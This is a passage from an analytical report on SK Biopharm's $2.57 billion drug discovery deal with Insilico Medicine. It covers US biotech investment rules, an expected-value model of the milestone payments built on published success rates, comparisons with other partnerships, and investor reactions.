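In October 2026 the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology but left out licensing deals, according to Liu's *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (2026). Bergeson's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”* (2026) describes a Senate bill from Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin. That bill would go further by letting the government review licensing deals too, according to Stacker's *If Congress starts reviewing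 licensing deals, diligence gets a documentation problem* (2026). SK Biopharm is Korean, so the bill might not apply to its agreement with Insilico unless SK Biopharm's American subsidiary became a party to the agreement.

In late October the government also blocked imports from BGI and two affiliates over alleged forced labor, which BGI denies, according to Tang (2026), in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. The ban does not cover Insilico, but it would affect any US laboratory that relies on the companies' sequencing machines.

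A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, generally bars Americans from giving Chinese companies access to genetic data on more than 100 people in the United States, with exceptions for some clinical research. Data on new molecules contain no patient records, so most of the partnership's work should fall outside the rule. It could apply if SK Biopharm's American subsidiary wanted to share its patients' genetic data with Insilico to check a target.

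## How much of the $2.57 billion is likely to be paid

If the drugs succeed at the published rates for brain drugs, SK Biopharm would pay Insilico about $39 million on average, or 1.5% of the headline value, with an even chance of paying $23 million or less. These estimates use a hypothetical payment schedule because the companies have not disclosed the real one, but under any schedule that ties most of the money to sales, the average payment would be a small fraction of $2.57 billion.

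### Why the headline value is a ceiling

The headline value adds up every possible payment as if each were certain. SK Biopharm would owe all of it only if all three targets led to approved drugs and, probably, each drug sold extremely well. If each target independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that, the chance of all three would be one in a billion. The real chance is somewhat higher because the programs share software and staff and may succeed or fail together, but it is still negligible.

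A better estimate weights each payment by the chance that it falls due. It also allows for the wait, since money due in ten years is worth less than money today:

**Value today = payment × probability ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years**

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 million due in ten and a half years is worth about $37 million today. If there is a 2% chance that it will fall due, it is worth about $0.7 million. Adding the results for all the milestones gives the expected value of the deal, before royalties.

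### A worked example for one target

Split evenly, the $2.568 billion in milestone payments comes to $856 million per target. In this invented schedule, $4.5 million of that is due during early research, $50 million at clinical steps, $100 million on approval and $701.5 million at sales thresholds.

The success rates for human trials come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 study by the trade group BIO and two partners. In neurology, 47.7% of drugs advanced from Phase 1, 26.8% from Phase 2 and 53.1% from Phase 3, and regulators approved 86.7% of those submitted. A neurology drug entering Phase 1 therefore had a 5.9% chance of approval, compared with 7.9% for all drugs. The neurology figures include epilepsy and migraine, where trials are easier than in ALS or Alzheimer's disease, so they may overstate a neuroimmune program's chances.

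For the earlier stages, the example uses Paul and colleagues' model, in which a new program has a 51% chance of producing a preclinical candidate, and the candidate has a 69% chance of passing its safety studies. The example assumes that it takes 18 months to reach a candidate and, as in the model, another nine years to reach approval.

The sales figures are guesses that assume an approved drug has a 30% chance of passing $500 million in yearly sales, a 15% chance of passing $1 billion and a 5% chance of passing $2 billion. For comparison, cenobamate is passing $500 million in yearly American sales for the first time in 2026, its seventh year on the market, so it would have triggered only the first of the three sales payments.

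| Event | Payment ($ million) | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment ($ million) | Years after signing | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate named | 4.5 | 51% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Phase 1 starts | 5 | 35% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Phase 2 starts | 15 | 17% | 2.5 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Phase 3 starts | 30 | 4.5% | 1.3 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Approval | 100 | 2.1% | 2.1 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| Yearly sales pass $500 million | 101.5 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
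| Yearly sales pass $1 billion | 200 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 16.5 | 0.1 |
| Yearly sales pass $2 billion | 400 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 18.5 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **856** | | **11.7** | | **6.9** |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The sales payments make up 82% of the $2.57 billion maximum but only 5% of the deal's value today. Nearly three-quarters of that value comes from the first three payments, which together make up 3% of the maximum.

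Expected milestone payments for all three targets total $35 million. Adding the $4.5 million upfront payment gives about $39 million, worth about $25 million today. This average is higher than the most likely result because a rare success would bring in so much. The chance that none of the three programs reaches Phase 3 is 87%, in which case SK Biopharm would pay at most $78 million, or 3% of the headline value.

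Royalties would add a little. If an approved drug averaged $400 million in yearly sales for ten years, a 5% royalty would bring Insilico $200 million. At a 2.1% chance of approval, expected royalties are about $4 million per target before discounting, more than twice what the sales milestones contribute.

### More hopeful and gloomier rates

In 2019, Wong, Siah and Lo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that 15% of CNS drugs entering Phase 1 win approval, well above BIO's 5.9%. They used older data and assumed that a drug seen in a later phase had passed any earlier phase missing from the records, which raises the rate. The hopeful case below uses clinical success rates that multiply to about 15%, and better odds in the laboratory. The gloomier case uses a clinical success rate of about 2%, closer to the record in Alzheimer's disease.

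| | Gloomier | Published rates | More hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program produces a candidate | 35% | 51% | 80% |
| Candidate passes safety studies | 60% | 69% | 90% |
| Drug advances from Phase 1 | 40% | 47.7% | 60% |
| Drug advances from Phase 2 | 15% | 26.8% | 45% |
| Drug advances from Phase 3 | 40% | 53.1% | 60% |
| Regulator approves | 80% | 86.7% | 92% |
| At least one approved drug from three targets | 1% | 6% | 29% |
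| Expected payments, including upfront | $19 million | $39 million | $121 million |
| Share of the headline value | 0.8% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Value today | $15 million | $25 million | $62 million |

Even in the hopeful case, more than 95% of the $2.57 billion goes unpaid on average. Zhavoronkov has cited odds closer to the pessimistic case, telling investors in August that the historical chance of taking a drug from a novel target to approval was less than 1%, according to Insilico Medicine's transcript of the call. But he was speaking about the whole industry and expects Insilico to do better. SK Biopharm's targets also may not be novel.

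### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the others at their published or original values. The starting point is $6.9 million per target in today's money.

| Assumption | Unfavorable case | Value today | Favorable case | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of producing a candidate | 35% | $4.8 million | 80% | $10.9 million |
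| Discount rate | 15% | $5.7 million | 5% | $8.7 million |
| Chance of passing safety studies | 60% | $6.3 million | 90% | $8.4 million |
| Chance of advancing from Phase 2 | 15% | $6.1 million | 45% | $8.2 million |
| Chances of passing the sales thresholds | Halved | $6.8 million | Doubled | $7.3 million |

The chance of producing a candidate has the largest effect on Insilico's expected income because every payment depends on it. This favors Insilico, whose record is strongest at this stage. The Phase 2 success rate has less effect, since most of the expected income would arrive before the Phase 2 results. That rate matters far more to patients and SK Biopharm than to Insilico because it largely determines whether a drug reaches the market.

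The schedule matters even more than the success rates. Moving $100 million per target from sales thresholds to clinical steps, in the same proportions as before, would more than double the value, to $14.6 million, without changing the headline figure. Two deals announced at $2.57 billion could therefore differ greatly in value, and outsiders can't tell whether this one is weighted toward clinical steps or sales thresholds.

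### What past deals have paid

Few studies have followed drug partnerships long enough to show what share of their headline value was paid. Companies often have to disclose a milestone payment only if it is large enough to matter to investors, and the last payments can come due 15 or more years after signing. The records of individual AI companies give some idea of the share paid.

Leah Liu, Insilico's head of capital markets, said on the August call that the company had realized $308 million by 30 June 2026 from deals with a total value of about $11 billion. That is 2.8% of the total. She said there was still $10.6 billion "to capture in future milestones", but this is the most Insilico could receive, and the company does not record it as an asset on its balance sheet. Its net assets were $547.1 million.

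The 2.8% figure is unfairly low as a measure of payouts because Insilico signed about $7.3 billion of the $11 billion in 2026, and those deals have had little time to pay out. The earlier deals were worth about $3.7 billion. If the $308 million includes the $115 million that Lilly agreed to pay upfront in March, the earlier deals have brought in at most $193 million, or about 5% of their value. Much of that was also upfront money, including $80 million that the American company Exelixis paid for a cancer drug in 2023.

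Recursion's partnership with Roche and its subsidiary Genentech is closer to the SK Biopharm deal because it is mainly about neuroscience. In 2021 the partners agreed on $150 million upfront and a possible total of about $12 billion. By October 2025 Recursion had received a little over $210 million, less than 2% of the total. The payments included $30 million for a map of how switching off each gene changes microglia, so a company can earn substantial payments for early research if the contract provides for them.

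These deals still have years to run, so their final shares will be higher. But most of the money so far has come from upfront payments, and SK Biopharm's was unusually small.

### How the deal compares with Insilico's others

Insilico had signed nine deals in 2026 by late August. The table shows those with the clearest terms. Most of the figures come from Insilico's interim report, and the Servier figure comes from the January announcement of that deal.

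| Partner | What the partner gets | Early payments | Headline value | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygtia | Half the rights to ISM8969 | $10 million upfront | $66 million | 15% |
| Servier | New research on cancer drugs | Up to $32 million, upfront and near-term | $888 million | 3.6% |
| Eli Lilly | Existing preclinical drugs and new research | $115 million upfront | About $2,750 million | 4.2% |
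| SK Biopharm | New research on three targets | $4.5 million upfront; up to $18 million with near-term milestones | $2,572.5 million | 0.2%; 0.7% |
| Takeda | New research | About $60 million in starting fees, near-term payments and milestones | About $600 million | 10% |

Insilico's partnership with Qilu Pharmaceutical on heart and metabolic drugs is worth up to $120 million, Fierce Biotech reports, but Insilico has not disclosed the size of the upfront payment. Across the industry, upfront payments have recently made up less than a tenth of headline values on average, according to J.P. Morgan's quarterly reviews of drug deals.

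The upfront share in the Lilly deal is 24 times that in the SK Biopharm deal, partly because Lilly licensed drugs that already exist. Based on the published rates above, a preclinical candidate is about twice as likely to lead to an approved drug as a program that has just started. That difference is far too small to explain a 24-fold gap.

Competition between buyers probably explains more. Zhavoronkov told investors that Insilico shows a finished candidate to many companies and tries to get them to bid against one another, which usually takes six to nine months. It can't do this with molecules that don't exist yet. Lilly is also far larger than SK Biopharm and can more easily risk $115 million.

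New research alone doesn't explain why early payments are a low share of SK Biopharm's deal. Servier's and Takeda's deals also cover new research, but their early payments are a much larger share of the total. Takeda's early payments are also more than three times SK Biopharm's in dollars, although its deal's headline value is less than a quarter as large.

The $2.57 billion maximum may be unusually high. If the SK Biopharm deal had a headline value of $500 million, the $18 million would be 3.6% of it, the same share as in the Servier deal. SK Biopharm risks little by agreeing to large sales milestones, because it would owe them only on a drug that already had very high sales. These milestones also let both companies announce a higher deal value.

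Insilico may have accepted a lower royalty in exchange. Liu said royalties in most of the company's deals range from high single digits to the mid-teens, while SK Biopharm's is in the single digits. That is at the bottom of the usual range or below it.

### What Insilico's accounts show

Most of Insilico's $106.3 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from upfront payments, which helped the company make a profit of $35.5 million, compared with a loss of $19.2 million a year earlier. The business brought in $79.0 million more cash than it spent, and Insilico ended June with about $585 million in cash and similar investments.

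The SK Biopharm deal contributed almost nothing to Insilico's expected profit. The Bamboo Works wrote that Insilico expected to become profitable after "cashing in" on its partnerships with Lilly, Takeda and SK Biopharm, but Insilico announced the Takeda deal only in July, and its revenue from all Korean clients in the first half was $955,000. SK Biopharm's share of that is unknown, but even the full amount would be only about a fifth of the $4.5 million upfront payment.

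SK Biopharm could have paid and the figure would still be low, because Insilico records nearly all its revenue gradually as it does the work, and the partners signed the agreement only eight days before the half-year ended. Insilico first records advance payments as contract liabilities, which are obligations to do work later. These liabilities rose from $2.1 million to $29.2 million in the six months, and SK Biopharm's payment may be part of the increase.

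Insilico's customers together owed it only $4.2 million on bills less than 90 days old, so those bills could not have included the full $4.5 million. Either SK Biopharm had already paid or Insilico had not yet recorded the bill. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have reported a milestone payment under the agreement, which is unsurprising after less than six months.

Insilico can afford to wait. It earned $7.8 million in bank interest in the first half, more than SK Biopharm's upfront payment. It is less clear whether its own profits will last. Insilico warns in its interim report that the business has "no guarantee or clear visibility on future revenue generation". According to 甄, Ren told investors that upfront payments would also supply most of the revenue in the second half. He hopes that milestone payments will eventually overtake them and make income steadier, but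 said this would take many deals.

The worked example supports his reasoning. One target brings in an expected $11.7 million over nearly two decades, and about half of all programs would earn no milestone payments. A company could count on a fairly steady income from 50 such programs, but not from three.

### Caution or weak commitment?

SK Biopharm presents the small upfront payment as prudent. If the research produces nothing, SK Biopharm loses $4.5 million plus its own staff costs and any shared laboratory costs. Insilico takes more of the early risk, which seems fair since it claims to be unusually good at early research. Insilico was already turning down some projects for lack of staff, so it presumably thought this one worthwhile. Zhavoronkov called it the company's "first big deal of this kind in Korea", and Insilico may have accepted less money to establish itself there.

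A less flattering view is that SK Biopharm has promised very little. The upfront payment equals less than three days of its third-quarter revenue, so it could easily leave the deal. The company has shown that it will pay far more for a drug it badly wants. It committed $400 million upfront to opakalim, and the remaining payments depend on development and approval, with no sales thresholds (Kim, 2026, *SK BIOPHARMACEUTICALS to Acquire New Epilepsy Drug 'Opakalim'*). It is also paying for the trials already under way.

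Opakalim is in late-stage trials, though, so the September deal with 1ST Biotherapeutics is a fairer comparison. The upfront payment was 0.6% of that deal's total value, or 1.3% counting the 1ST stock that 황 reports SK Biopharm bought. SK Biopharm seems to pay little upfront for any early program, so its terms with Insilico are weak evidence that it doubts Insilico in particular and no evidence that it is confident in the company.

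### How investors reacted

Gordon reports that Insilico's shares rose 5.6% that day, after the companies announced the deal at midday in Hong Kong. The timing suggests that the news caused at least part of the rise.

The rise in Insilico's shares looks large compared with what the deal is likely to pay. Gordon put the shares 35% above their level at the stock market listing. If that level is the offer price, Insilico was worth about $2.4 billion, and the day's gain added roughly $125 million. That is about twice the present value of the upfront and milestone payments in the hopeful case. Investors may have expected the deal to attract other partners, or given too much weight to the $2.5 billion figure.

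The 1.7% fall in SK Biopharm's shares is harder to interpret. The $4.5 million payment is too small to explain it, and a 1.7% drop is ordinary for a stock that was already doing badly that year. Some investors may have disliked the move into a new field, but one day's trading isn't enough to tell.

Insilico's next large deal, with Takeda, shows how unreliable these reactions are. It promised more than three times as much early money as the SK Biopharm deal, yet Insilico's shares fell by more than 4% after the news, according to a July headline in National Business Daily.
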